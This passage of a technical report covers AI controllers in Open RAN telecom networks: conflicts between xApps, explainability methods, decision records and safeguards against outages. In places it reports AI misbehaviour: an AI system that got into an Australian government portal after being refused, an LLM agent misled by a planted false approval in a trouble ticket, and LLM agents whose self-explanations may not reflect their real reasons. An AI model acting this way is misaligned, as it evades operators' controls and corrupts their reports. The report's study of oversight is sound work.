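ZODIAC is less good at finding a conflict that nobody suspects. In the implicit case, one xApp chose each phone's base station and the other set the base stations' power. Each had learned to keep total power within a budget, but together they sometimes exceeded it. The likely reason is distribution shift, as the power xApp was trained with a simple rule for connecting phones and the other xApp created crowding that was absent from that training. Fang and colleagues call the budget a hidden constraint, but they gave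 it to ZODIAC to search for breaches. ZODIAC couldn't have looked for the erased cap without similar information.

### XAI4C's detection of conflicts in service

Operators can also look for conflicts while the applications are running. In *XAI4C*, Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues (2025) simulated three xApps. The first, a reinforcement learning agent, divided capacity between a broadband slice and a low-delay slice. The second limited total capacity to save energy, and the third limited the coding rate to suit the available computing power. These two limits could leave the first xApp with too little capacity to serve the slices properly.

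XAI4C starts its analysis only after performance has fallen. It uses an explanation method to estimate how much each input influenced the results, compares the estimates with those from a stable period, and classifies the cause as either a conflict or worse radio conditions. Its accuracy was 61%, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve if both causes were equally common. Varshney and colleagues report a 30% improvement over a detector based on PACIFISTA. Whether the 30% is relative or in percentage points, it implies that that detector's accuracy was below 50%, which makes it a weak benchmark. PACIFISTA was also designed for use before deployment.

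XAI4C needed 10 time steps of data to detect a conflict, while the competing method needed 17. Each step lasted a millisecond, so the difference was 7 milliseconds. This comparison excludes the time needed to compute the explanation, which was about a third of a second.

After detecting a conflict, XAI4C raised the capacity limit, the coding rate or both. The broadband data rate then stayed near or above demand, whereas without XAI4C it often fell well short. In effect, XAI4C resolved the conflict by favouring service quality over energy saving. Varshney and colleagues don't report how much this reduced the energy saving.

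### LLM agents as coordinators

Li and colleagues assigned coordination to two LLM agents. When an operator submits new requests, such as a minimum data rate for video users, a reasoning agent decides which to accept and which xApps should serve them. Ordinary software then installs the xApps and measures performance for two minutes. If any target fails, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause and the reasoning agent tries again, for up to ten attempts in total.

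The team tested this system on a simulated network with 300 users and a catalogue of 17 xApps, most of which used machine learning. Across ten cases there were 29 new requests, six of them deliberately impossible. A case counted as compliant if every request already in service and every newly accepted one met its targets. The LLM figures are averages of five runs:

| Method | Compliant cases out of 10 | New requests accepted | Attempts per case |
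|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents, GPT-OSS 120B | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.16 |
| The same without diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.28 |
| LLM agents, Qwen 72B | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.88 |
| The same without diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Filter using estimated causes and effects | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA-style filter, limit 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA-style filter, limit 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stricter filters kept the network compliant by rejecting every request. With a looser limit, the PACIFISTA-style filter accepted one request, and nine of the ten cases failed. This suggests that severity scores from separate tests are a poor basis for deciding what to install, although Li and colleagues had to adapt PACIFISTA to their setting.

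The comparison also favours the LLM agents because they could retry after a failure, while the filters had only one attempt. On a live network, every failed attempt would give some customers poor service for two minutes. The number of requests the GPT-OSS agents accepted also varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 3.8).

The erased cap shows how the agents handle an implicit conflict. After the first attempt, the diagnosis agent correctly identified the overwritten record. The reasoning agent then tried and failed to set the cap with a different xApp, and finally rejected the request. The phone's existing 2-megabit limit stayed in force throughout. The agents protected the existing service, but the operator didn't get the cap, and an engineer would still have to repair the software.

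### Finding an implicit conflict before it does harm

*Priority rules* are the simplest remedy. If the quality application always outranks the energy application, carrier B stays on and the oscillation ends, but the operator loses the energy saving. These rules suit direct conflicts, in which software can detect two commands for the same parameter and discard one. They can't detect implicit conflicts, because nothing in the commands shows that they conflict.

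*Central coordination* uses a program that oversees all the applications. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a framework inside the near-real-time RIC that monitors the applications' control messages and could stop contradictory commands before they reach a cell. For a link that nobody has recorded, however, a coordinator has to wait until performance falls, as XAI4C and the LLM agents do, though it can limit the harm by reversing the change quickly. Replacing all the applications with one central algorithm would avoid conflicts between them, but Brach del Prever and colleagues consider this infeasible because there are too many combinations of settings and network states.

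*Joint training* can deal with an implicit conflict without anyone identifying it. Agents that train together can learn to avoid combinations of actions that reduce the reward. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* reports that two xApps that shared their intended actions achieved higher data rates and lost fewer packets than xApps that learned independently. But rival suppliers may not be willing to develop their products together, as *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) points out. The suppliers would probably also have to repeat the training whenever one of them released a new version.

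*Testing before deployment* can find an unknown link if the applications run together in the test. Suppliers don't have to share their designs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Li and colleagues' 17 xApps form 136 pairs, which take about 23 hours to test at ten minutes per pair. A catalogue of 100 applications has 4,950 pairs and would take 34 days. Those figures cover only one set of network conditions and no groups of three or more. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* notes that a conflict may not appear even when a pair runs together. A search like ZODIAC's can help testers choose the conditions most likely to expose one.

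Of these approaches, therefore, only joint testing and joint training can catch an unknown link before it affects customers, and both depend on how realistic the test environment is. Li and colleagues discovered the erased cap on a single test cell with two 5G modems and no customers. A simulator that applied each xApp's settings directly, without the real control software, would not have revealed it.

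## What operators can learn about an AI decision

Engineers can explain the erased cap because both xApps wrote to a control record that people can read. A neural network's decision is harder to trace because the model computes it from telemetry using thousands or millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. An engineer could read them all and still not know why the model switched off a carrier at 2 a.m.

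*Interpretability* covers both finding out why a controller made a decision and predicting what it will do. Engineers can test their understanding of a controller by predicting how it will respond to a new set of measurements. If they can't, they haven't understood it, even if they have studied its explanations and found them clear.

Researchers use "interpretability" in different ways. Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLORA*, reserve it for accounts of a model's internal design and use "explainability" for the wider task of justifying its outputs in terms people understand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds no consensus on how to classify explanation methods, but it distinguishes *local* explanations, which cover a single action, from *global* ones, which describe the whole policy. An operator needs a local explanation to investigate a fault and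 a global one to decide whether to deploy a controller.

### Four things that pass for an explanation

Suppose a controller has switched off carrier B at 2 a.m. and an engineer asks why. The answer could take any of these forms:

- *A readable model.* The controller is itself a short rule, such as "switch B off when its load is below 20%". The engineer reads the rule that made the decision.
- *A computed explanation.* The controller is a neural network, and separate software analyses it afterwards. The software might estimate that B's low load contributed most to the decision.
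- *A decision record.* The operator has stored the telemetry, the model version and the settings, so the engineer can run the decision again.
- *An LLM's account.* A language model writes that B went off because traffic was low and the neighbouring cells had capacity to spare.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the output. A readable model is automatically faithful because the rule operators read is the rule that ran. A decision record contains no reasons, so faithfulness doesn't apply to it. A computed explanation or an LLM's account can be wrong, and nothing in the network will reveal the error, because carrier B switches off regardless of how the decision is explained afterwards.

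### Shapley values

Many computed explanations use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In a controller, the players are the inputs and the result is the model's output. SHAP, a widely used program, estimates these values.

A hypothetical controller gives a sleeping carrier a switch-on score based on two inputs, the utilisation of the neighbouring carrier and the throughput its users get. The score is 10 with neither input, 40 with utilisation alone, 20 with throughput alone and 70 with both. The explanation has to divide the 60-point rise from 10 to 70 between the two inputs.

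If utilisation comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 40, a gain of 30. If it comes second, it raises the score from 20 to 70, a gain of 50. The average, 40, is its Shapley value. Throughput adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values sum to 60, the total rise in the score from 10 to 70.

With n inputs, the value of input i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

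The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S.

Shapley values don't show how the inputs work together. A second controller could score 50 with utilisation alone and 30 with throughput alone but, like the first, 10 with neither and 70 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 40 and 20. If both controllers switch the carrier on at a score of 45 and the throughput reading goes missing, the second will switch it on and the first won't. An engineer couldn't have predicted this difference from the Shapley values alone.

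The values also depend on how the software represents an unknown input. A neural network needs a number for every input, so the software fills the gap with typical values from a reference set. Daytime and night-time reference sets can give different explanations of the same decision. Exact calculation can also take too long, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input. Thirty inputs make more than a billion sets, so the software has to take a sample or use an approximation.

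Shapley values can still show that a controller has learned an undesirable habit. *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control* applied them, before deployment, to an agent that accepts or rejects requests for network slices. It examined cases in which the agent rejected a request although the network had enough capacity, and found that the agent was responding mostly to network congestion and hardly to the request itself. This prevented overload but made the agent too cautious. Comparing the rejections with the spare capacity would have exposed the problem without Shapley values, but they added a likely reason for it, which helps a developer decide what to change.

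### EXPLORA's graph of actions and effects

Fiandrino and colleagues developed EXPLORA for a controller whose decisions Shapley values couldn't usefully explain. Its reinforcement learning agent divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among a broadband slice, a slice for simple machines and a low-delay slice. For each slice, it also picks one of three rules for deciding whose data goes first. The controller receives 90 numbers, which are ten readings of three measurements for each slice. An autoencoder compresses them to nine before they reach the agent. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, can show that the fourth compressed number mattered most, but engineers don't know what that number stands for.

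SHAP was also slow, taking about 26 hours to explain 30-minute experiments with four or more users. Fiandrino and colleagues then tried to imitate the agent with decision trees, which are readable chains of yes-or-no questions. The trees predicted only 19–59% of the agent's actions, depending on the experiment.

EXPLORA therefore leaves the inside of the agent alone and records what it does and what happens next:

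1. Each distinct action becomes a point in a graph. In an example on slides by Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, one action gives 36 blocks to broadband, 3 to machines and 11 to the low-delay slice, along with a scheduling rule for each.
2. EXPLORA attaches to that point the data rates, packet counts and queue lengths that followed the action.
3. An arrow connects each action to the next one the agent took.
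4. EXPLORA sorts the arrows by whether the agent changed the blocks, the scheduling rules, both or neither, and compares the measurements at the two ends.
5. A small decision tree summarises which kind of change went with which effect.

An agent that favours broadband changed both blocks and scheduling in about half of its steps, and changed neither in about 5%. According to the summary, it changes both to raise the data rate. The measurements hardly change when it adjusts only the scheduling, but the data rate falls when it adjusts only the blocks, a result Fiandrino and colleagues call surprising. Producing this explanation took 2.3 seconds on average.

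The surprising result rests on very little data. The summary tree was built from 21 data points, and each of its two branches for steps that changed only the blocks contains a single one. The summary is also worded as if the agent uses an action "to" achieve an effect, but the graph shows only that the effect followed the action. If demand fell at that moment, the data rate would have dropped whatever the agent did. EXPLORA can show an operator what usually happens after an action, which helps with prediction, but it can't show which measurements led the agent to choose that action.

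EXPLORA can also correct actions before they reach the network. It intercepts the agent's command and looks up the average reward that has followed the same action. If this is below the average reward of recent steps, EXPLORA checks which actions have previously followed the same point in the graph and substitutes the one with the best rewards. Fiandrino and colleagues tested this on the Colosseum emulator with 42 phones and seven base stations, placed as in a real network in Rome. The data rate rose by 4% at the median and 10% in the tail of the distribution.

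These gains show that a memory of past results is useful, but they are not evidence that the explanations are right, because the correction works without anyone reading them. In one variant, for an agent that favours the low-delay slice, EXPLORA deliberately chose actions with a lower expected reward, and the longest queues became shorter. Since these actions seem to have served the slice better, the reward was probably a poor measure of what the operator wanted.

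### Rules that an engineer can read

Later researchers have tried to make the explanations shorter or to replace the neural network with something readable. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) translates numbers into terms such as "the number of users has risen into the top quarter of its range". A graph describing the slicing agent this way needs at most 180 points, compared with 31,752 possible points in EXPLORA. This loses detail, because two quite different loads in the same quarter of the range look identical.

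Duttagupta and colleagues used SymbXRL to compare two versions of the slicing agent, one rewarded mainly for broadband speed and the other for short queues in the low-delay slice. The second kept those queues only slightly shorter, so changing the reward weights had not done what the designers intended. A chart of queue lengths could have shown this too, but SymbXRL also showed that the second version changed its allocations more erratically.

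SymbXRL also corrects an agent's actions. Duttagupta and colleagues tested it with an agent that chooses which of seven users a base station with many antennas should serve at once. In ten test runs, replacing weak actions with better ones from similar past situations raised the total reward by a median of 12%. They also barred one user from service for about 500 steps, as an operator might for policy reasons. Deleting that user from each decision made the reward fall quickly, whereas choosing past actions that had left the user out raised it.

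*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRAN, which turns a trained agent into formulas or rules that then run the network in its place. Experts first name a few concepts, such as "load of the target cell". Small neural networks learn to compute a value between 0 and 1 for each concept from the telemetry. DeRAN then searches for short formulas or rules that use these values to reproduce the original agent's choices.

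For the broadband slice's share of capacity, it found the score

log(1 + D) + 1.32Q + 0.62DQ − 1.86L − 0.45S

where D is broadband demand, Q signal quality, L the load on the slices and S the stress on the low-delay slice. An engineer can see that more demand raises the share and more load lowers it. For handovers, DeRAN produced four rules:

1. Switch if the target cell's signal value exceeds the current cell's by more than 0.12 and the target's load value is below 0.47.
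2. Otherwise, switch if the current signal value is below 0.32 and the target's is above 0.58.
3. Otherwise, switch if the value for poor service is above 0.50, the target's signal value is above 0.63 and its load value is below 0.42.
4. Otherwise, stay.

Rules this short let an engineer find possible faults by reading them. Rule 2 ignores load, so it can send a phone with a weak signal to a full cell. Rule 3 doesn't compare the two cells. Suppose their signal values are 0.65 and 0.70, both load values are 0.30, and the phone's service is poor for some other reason. Rule 3 switches the phone to the second cell. If service stays poor and the values don't change when the cells swap roles, the rule then sends the phone back. DeRAN makes a decision every half second, so the phone could keep switching until something changes. When Lu and colleagues removed one of DeRAN's safety checks, they found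 that the rules occasionally sent phones back and forth under extreme load.

There are two such checks. One corrects actions that break fixed limits, such as the total capacity. The other uses a small neural network to estimate the risk of poor service and, if the risk is high, substitutes a past action that worked in a similar situation. An indoor 5G test with 14 phones shows how much the slicing controller depends on them:

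| Controller | Reward, compared with the original agent | Cases below the target data rate | Cases above the delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural agent | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Readable formulas with both checks | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Readable formulas without checks | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Neural network on the same concepts, with both checks | 87% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

DeRAN broke fewer service targets than the original agent, but the formulas alone broke far more, so the improvement came from the checks. When Lu and colleagues kept the checks and replaced the formulas with a neural network, the reward was higher and fewer cases fell below the target data rate, but more exceeded the delay limit. They don't report how the original agent performs with the same checks. In this experiment, readability reduced performance somewhat, so the argument for it depends on what engineers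 can do with the rules.

DeRAN is also less readable than its rules suggest. Neural networks still compute the concept values, so a signal value of 0.32 doesn't correspond to a fixed strength in decibels. Whenever the second check is triggered, the action comes from a store of past decisions instead of the written rule. An engineer investigating an incident would need to know whether the check had been triggered.

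### The Ericsson and Telenor energy-saving case

Telenor, the Norwegian operator, and the equipment maker Ericsson have tried explanations on an agent that saves energy by controlling when a base station's antennas are active. Ericsson describes two stages. Before deployment, engineers used Shapley values to check which inputs the agent relied on. Afterwards they used a method called Autonomous Policy Explanations, which answers questions in plain language based on past actions and network states. Asked when it activates an antenna, the agent's explainer gave two conditions:

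- throughput on layer 2 is low (86%)
- utilisation of layers 1 and 3 is high and throughput on layer 2 is low (67%)

Ericsson doesn't say what the percentages measure. The first could mean that the agent activates an antenna in 86% of situations with low throughput, or that 86% of all activations happen when throughput is low. The second reading seems more likely. The 67% rule repeats the condition of the 86% rule and adds two signs of heavy use. Under the first reading, these extra signs would make the agent *less* likely to add capacity, which would be odd. Under the second, the stricter rule should have the lower percentage, as it does here.

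The difference between the two readings matters to an operator. Suppose the agent activates antennas 100 times a day, 86 of them when throughput is low. If throughput was low 90 times that day, the agent failed to respond four times. If it was low 500 times, the agent failed to respond 414 times. Under the second reading, the score is the share of activations that happened when throughput was low. That is 86% in both cases, so it doesn't show how often the agent failed to respond to low throughput, which is the failure customers would notice.

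When a simple rule describes most of an AI system's decisions, the exceptions deserve more attention than the rule. An exception may be a good decision that the rule is too simple to describe, such as one made because another layer had spare capacity, or it may be a mistake. Exceptions probably matter little if they are scattered, but they may matter more if they all fall on the evening of a football match. To find out, an operator needs a list of the exceptions with the time, cell and telemetry for each.

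Ericsson says that the agent was later deployed in a customer's network and that the explanations established the customer's trust. It cites a Telenor announcement, which describes a proof of concept. The agent trained on real data in a simulator, and the energy savings of up to 4% for radio units were simulated. Telenor's *How can AI agents ensure a self-driving and more sustainable future* reports a preliminary saving of 3%, with 17% fewer breaches of a 20-megabit throughput limit, and states that the work still has to be verified in the real world. Neither page has a date, so a live deployment may have followed, but there are no published results from one, or evidence of whether the explanations revealed an error there.

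Another Ericsson example shows how a short answer can mislead. One question is when an antenna tilts upwards, and the explainer answers that it does so when the cell has good signal quality and high throughput. Another is what happens when coverage is low, and the explainer answers that the antenna will tilt upwards. Both answers may be true of the same agent, but an engineer who read only the first would probably not have predicted the second.

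### Accounts written by language models

Ericsson has also used an LLM to turn computed explanations into prose, which it considers more flexible than fixed question-and-answer methods. In its example, an engineer asks when an agent that controls antenna tilt takes "Action 2". The LLM's answer lists three sets of conditions, with frequencies of 15.52%, 1.64% and 0.25%. If these are shares of all decisions, the agent takes Action 2 about 17% of the time. If they are shares of Action 2 decisions, about 83% of those decisions are left unexplained. A reader can't tell which meaning is right, even though the text is fluent and the figures are given to two decimal places.

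In that example, the LLM at least starts from a separate analysis of the controller. An LLM agent that explains its own decision may have no such analysis. It generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match what led to the action. Ericsson warns that step-by-step explanations from LLMs have the usual reliability problems of these models. For example, an agent misled by a false claim of approval in a trouble ticket might report that a manager had approved the change.

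An operator can treat such an account as a hypothesis to test. If the stated reason for rerouting traffic is an overloaded link, an engineer can replay the case on a copy of the system with that link's load set to normal. If the agent still reroutes the traffic in most runs, the overload was probably not the reason. Ericsson also suggests linking LLMs to a structured store of telecom concepts and actual network configurations, so that explanations use defined terms. This should reduce factual errors about the network, but an explanation can describe the network accurately and still give the wrong reason for a decision.

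### Do explanations make control safer?

A computed explanation can make a controller safer only if it is faithful. The usual measure for a set of rules is *fidelity*, the share of the controller's decisions that the rules reproduce. The decision trees that Fiandrino and colleagues tried did very badly on this measure. But high fidelity can mislead, as high average accuracy can, because rules that match almost every decision could still be wrong in every storm.

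Some researchers compare their explanations with those of other methods. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, by Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, describes an agent whose network produces an explanation along with each action. The agent performed nearly as well as the best deep-learning method, and its global explanations correlated strongly with those from two established techniques. This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since all three could miss the same thing. A more direct test is to change an input listed as decisive in the explanation and see whether the action changes, then do the same with an input listed as irrelevant.

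Reinforcement learning makes faithful explanations harder to produce, because an agent may act on what it expects to happen later. It might wake a cell at 9:50 p.m. because in training a certain pattern of quiet traffic usually came before a crowd. A list of important inputs would show low load as the reason for adding capacity, which looks like an error. Guo, Zhong and colleagues, in *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, warn that such lists can mislead when an action's value lies in relieving later congestion. They recommend explanations that state what would have changed the decision, such as a shorter predicted queue. They also point out that explanations computed afterwards are plausible but don't guarantee that an action respects hard limits, which operators need a guardrail to enforce.

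The second requirement is speed. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, an explanation in the near-real-time RIC may have to arrive with the action, within ten milliseconds to one second. SHAP, at 26 hours, is too slow for the slicing agent, and XAI4C, at a third of a second, would be fast enough only for the slower xApps. One method in the survey explains decisions using *attention weights*, which the agent already computes to decide how much each input counts, so it adds little computation. DeRAN's rules take under 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of decisions, less than a tenth of the original agent's time.

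At one second per explanation, an engineer would need 27 years to read the explanations for one day of decisions in the example network of 10,000 cells. The speed of an explanation method therefore matters only if software uses the explanations, as EXPLORA does when it replaces an action. Explanations are useful to people before deployment, when there is time to study the policy, and after an incident. In both cases, a method that takes an hour may be good enough.

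The third requirement is that explanations help engineers find errors. Jacobs and colleagues (2022) provide some of the best evidence that they can, from models used in network security. Their tool, Trustee, builds a decision tree from a model and its training data. The trees showed that some models relied on shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the data that happen to go with the right answer. For example, if all the attacks in a dataset came from one computer, a model could score perfectly by recognising that computer rather than the attacks. An ordinary test would miss this problem because held-out data from the same recording would contain the same pattern, but a decision tree that checked the computer's address first would reveal it.

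That result supports using explanations before deployment. It is weaker evidence for using them with controllers, because a security model classifies traffic, whereas a controller's actions change its later inputs. The researchers who found the shortcuts were also looking for them and had time to spare, unlike engineers on a night shift.

The EXPLORA, SymbXRL and DeRAN studies did not test their explanations on engineers. Duttagupta and colleagues judged clarity themselves, and Lu and colleagues counted the symbols in a rule. *BRAIN* (2026) describes explainable reinforcement learning as very little explored in wireless networks. A proper trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could plant faults in some controllers, give half of the engineers explanations and the other half only telemetry, and count the faults each group found and the healthy controllers it wrongly rejected.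 Wrong rejections matter too, as does the chance that a convincing explanation leads engineers to approve a faulty controller. Without such a trial, it is plausible but unproven that explanations make live control safer.

### Records that let engineers reconstruct a decision

In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, argues that logs alone aren't enough for operators to reconstruct an AI decision after something has gone wrong. He says "you can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," and wants operators to be able to establish where the model came from, what data trained it, what instructions it received, which agent acted, what it changed and whether it had permission.

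A survey by TM Forum and IBM found that 72% of operators believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. TM Forum now offers a certification, so it has an interest in showing this gap. Operators' logs may not provide the missing evidence. A typical entry might read "02:00, carrier B off, energy application". It identifies the application and the action, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the load was really low, whether a reading was missing, or whether last week's version of the model would have done the same. A log that satisfies a legal duty may also lack this information.

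To reconstruct a decision, the operator has to store the telemetry exactly as the controller received it, including late and missing values. If engineers later fetch the load for 2 a.m. from the main database, they may get a corrected figure that the controller never received. The operator also has to record the model's version and settings, the action the model proposed, any change a guardrail made to it, and the command that reached the network. For DeRAN, for instance, the record would have to show whether the action came from a rule or from the store of past decisions.

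If the controller is deterministic, engineers can then rerun the decision and get the same result. This lets them experiment, although the rerun alone doesn't tell them why the controller acted. They can raise carrier B's load one point at a time until the controller leaves the carrier on, or test whether changing the inputs with the highest Shapley values changes the decision.

Operators need a fuller record of an LLM agent's decisions, because the agent may act differently if it is run again. They have to keep all the text the model received, the result of every tool call, and the model's output at each step. Deutsche Telekom says that its RAN Guardian Agent records the measures it carries out. To reconstruct a mistaken decision about a concert, engineers would also need a copy of the web page as the agent read it, because the page may have changed since then.

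Small controllers produce a manageable amount of data to store. If each decision in the example network used 90 numbers of four bytes, like the slicing controller in EXPLORA, the inputs would take up about 311 gigabytes a day. An operator could keep every decision for a few weeks and after that only the unusual ones, as long as it defines what counts as unusual before deleting the old records.

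## How an AI error can become an outage or a security failure

Most wrong decisions by a controller do little harm before the next decision corrects them. For an error to become a major outage, four things have to be true:

1. The controller can change something that service depends on.
2. It will sometimes make a wrong change.
3. The wrong change reaches many users before anybody catches it.
4. Recovery is slow.

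Operators have a safeguard against each of these. Narrow permissions limit what a controller can change, and guardrails block some of its wrong changes. A staged rollout limits how many users a wrong change reaches, and rollback shortens the recovery. A rough formula for the expected harm in a year, in user-hours without service, is

H = n × p × (1 − g) × u × t

where n is the number of changes that could do serious damage, p the share of them that are wrong, g the share of wrong changes that guardrails block, u the number of users affected and t the hours until service returns.

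Suppose a controller makes 10,000 network changes a year and one is wrong. Without safeguards, the wrong change cuts off a million users for ten hours, which is 10 million user-hours. Guardrails that block 80% of wrong changes, a staged rollout that exposes only 1% of users, and a rollback within 15 minutes would together reduce the expected harm to 500 user-hours.

That figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one wrong change in a hundred defeats all three at once, the expected harm rises 200-fold, to about 100,000 user-hours. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from errors that disable several safeguards together, for example by cutting off the engineers who would have reversed the change.

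### The Dutch regulator's four risk factors

An early attempt to grade this kind of risk came from the Netherlands. In a study for the Dutch telecoms regulator, van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues (2020), in *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures*, named four characteristics that make an AI system in a network more or less dangerous:

- *Autonomy* is how far the system learns and acts without people.
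- *Predictability* is how well people can judge in advance whether it will work in all situations. It depends partly on how thoroughly they have tested it and whether outsiders can manipulate its data.
- The *action framework* is the range of things it can do, from tuning one parameter to controlling traffic.
- The *sphere of influence* is how much of the network it reaches. A central system reaches far more than one in a single base station.

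A harmful event is more likely when an AI system is highly autonomous and hard to predict, and it is more damaging when the system can take a wide range of actions and affect a large part of the network.

The study bases its scoring on an older method from industrial safety, which multiplies scores for probability, exposure and effect. If the product exceeds 320, the operator should consider stopping the activity. An event that is unlikely but possible in the long term scores 1 for probability, a controller that runs constantly scores 10 for exposure, and a disaster with a few deaths scores 40 for effect. The product is 400, which is above the threshold even though the event is unlikely. If a limit on the controller's actions reduced the worst effect to a score of 3, the product would be 30, and the risk would need only attention.

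Van der Vorst and colleagues wrote before operators began giving LLM agents access to their networks, and they defined AI as deep learning trained on large amounts of data. Their four factors still fit the newer systems. For example, an LLM agent that can issue any command an engineer can has a very wide action framework. But none of the factors measures how long recovery takes. The researchers mention this problem only in passing, warning that correcting a faulty model may require retraining and leave the system unavailable for unacceptably long.

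### Permission to change the network

Many controllers in service can change only radio settings, so a bad decision by one of them can't normally disconnect a country. T-Mobile's chief executive, Srini Gopalan, has described automatic adjustment of antenna tilt in the company's live network, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile is no longer just a traditional network*. TelecomTV reported in November 2026 that Verizon had demonstrated AI that steers traffic on its live network.

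Operators can use permissions to limit what an AI error can affect. An energy-saving controller needs to switch carriers on and off, but it doesn't need access to routing in the core network. For an LLM agent, the operator can provide separate tools for reading and writing, and leave out any tool the task doesn't require.

AI controllers with narrow permissions can still cause a widespread outage if many of them make the same error. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model each control a single cell and can put only that cell to sleep. If a telemetry fault makes load appear to be zero everywhere, all 10,000 cells may go to sleep at once. The operator therefore also needs an overall limit, such as allowing no more than 5% of the cells in any area to sleep at the same time. No single copy can enforce that limit, because it has no information about what the others are doing.

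An agent may also find a way around a restriction. TelecomTV mentions a recent incident in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after the portal refused its first request. To keep an agent out of the core, operators should therefore set the routers to reject commands from the agent's account, regardless of its instructions.

These restrictions remove some of the benefit of using AI. A controller that can adjust only one cell can't balance load across a city, and coordinating many cells is one of the main reasons for using AI. Operators will want to widen a controller's permissions as it proves useful, so the first premise is likely to become true of more systems over time.

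### Guardrails against wrong changes

Unfamiliar conditions, falsified inputs and random variation in an LLM's output will sometimes lead even a very reliable controller to make a wrong change. Engineers also make mistakes, perhaps more per change, but AI errors are still a concern if even an occasional one does serious damage. A guardrail can block some of these damaging changes without any improvement to the model.

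A useful guardrail checks more than the size of each number. For an energy-saving controller it might check that:

- the new setting is within a fixed range
- the cell hasn't already changed in the last ten minutes
- enough neighbouring cells are awake to cover the area
- the load reading is recent and the sensor is working

Van der Vorst and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses moisture sensors in the ground to predict when cables will corrode. If a sensor breaks and keeps sending the same reading, the model treats that reading as real, and the operator finds the corroded cable too late. A guardrail that used the same sensor would approve the same mistake. They suggest using duplicate sensors or a different kind of information.

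Guardrails catch values that are impossible or clearly dangerous, but not plausible mistakes. If a controller may set power between 20 and 40 watts, a guardrail will accept 22 watts where people need 38. Tightening the range to 35–40 watts would catch this error but also block most of the energy savings. The operator could make the limits depend on conditions, with a higher minimum when the cell is busy, but each added condition makes the guardrail more like a second controller that somebody has to test.

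### Safe reinforcement learning for antenna tilt

*Safe reinforcement learning* is meant to build limits into the learning itself. Antenna tilt is a good example because mistakes have obvious physical effects. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but can leave people at the edge of the cell without coverage. Tilting it up reaches those people but increases interference with neighbouring cells.

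An agent rewarded only for total data rate may neglect the people at the edge. *Constrained* reinforcement learning keeps a separate count of the harm, the cost C, and searches for the policy that maximises the expected reward R while keeping

E[C] ≤ d

where C could be the share of phones without a usable signal and d the most the operator will accept. In training, this often becomes a single objective,

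E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit d. The training program raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d, until the agent finds a policy that keeps the cost within the limit.

The limit applies only to an average. With d at 2%, an agent could meet it and still leave everybody without coverage on two days out of 100. The agent also breaks the limit while it is learning, so developers have to do the early training in a simulator or on stored data. The measured loss of coverage can also be too low, because a phone that loses coverage stops sending reports. A bad tilt may therefore remove the people it harms from the telemetry.

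Two other methods deal with individual decisions. The first is a *shield*, fixed software outside the agent that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. It might forbid any tilt change of more than one degree at a time, or any downward tilt when the neighbouring site has failed. Van der Vorst and colleagues call the general arrangement a rule-constrained closed loop, in which the system acts directly but breaking a hard rule blocks the action or disables the system.

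The second method starts from the existing rule for setting the tilt and lets the agent depart from it only where there is enough evidence. The developer counts how often each action appears in the records for each kind of situation and sets a minimum of, say, 100. If the records contain 500 upward tilts in heavy traffic with all neighbours working, the agent may learn from them and choose differently from the existing rule. The agent has to do what the existing rule would have done if the records contain only three upward tilts after a neighbouring site failed. With 100 independent cases, the random error in the estimated benefit is about a tenth of the normal variation between individual results.

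This protects the operator from confident guesses, but in rare conditions, when automatic tilt adjustment could help most, the agent performs no better than the rule it replaces. For example, T-Mobile uses AI to adjust antennas when nearby sites go down, according to Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*. A gap in coverage after a storm may not resemble anything in the records. An operator could add simulated failures to the data, but the agent's safety would then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

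### How fast a wrong change spreads

Operators usually limit the spread of an error by applying a change in stages. An operator might try the change on ten cells, compare them with similar unchanged cells, and then extend it to 100, 1,000 and all 10,000. With a half-hour wait after each of the first three stages, the rollout takes an hour and a half. An error that appears in the first stage reaches 0.1% of the network.

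The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a bad setting raises the share of dropped calls from 1% to 2%. In one cell with 100 calls, that means one extra dropped call, which could easily be chance. In ten cells with 100 calls each, about 20 calls would drop instead of 10, and chance alone would usually change that number by only about three. The first stage should also include both busy and quiet cells.

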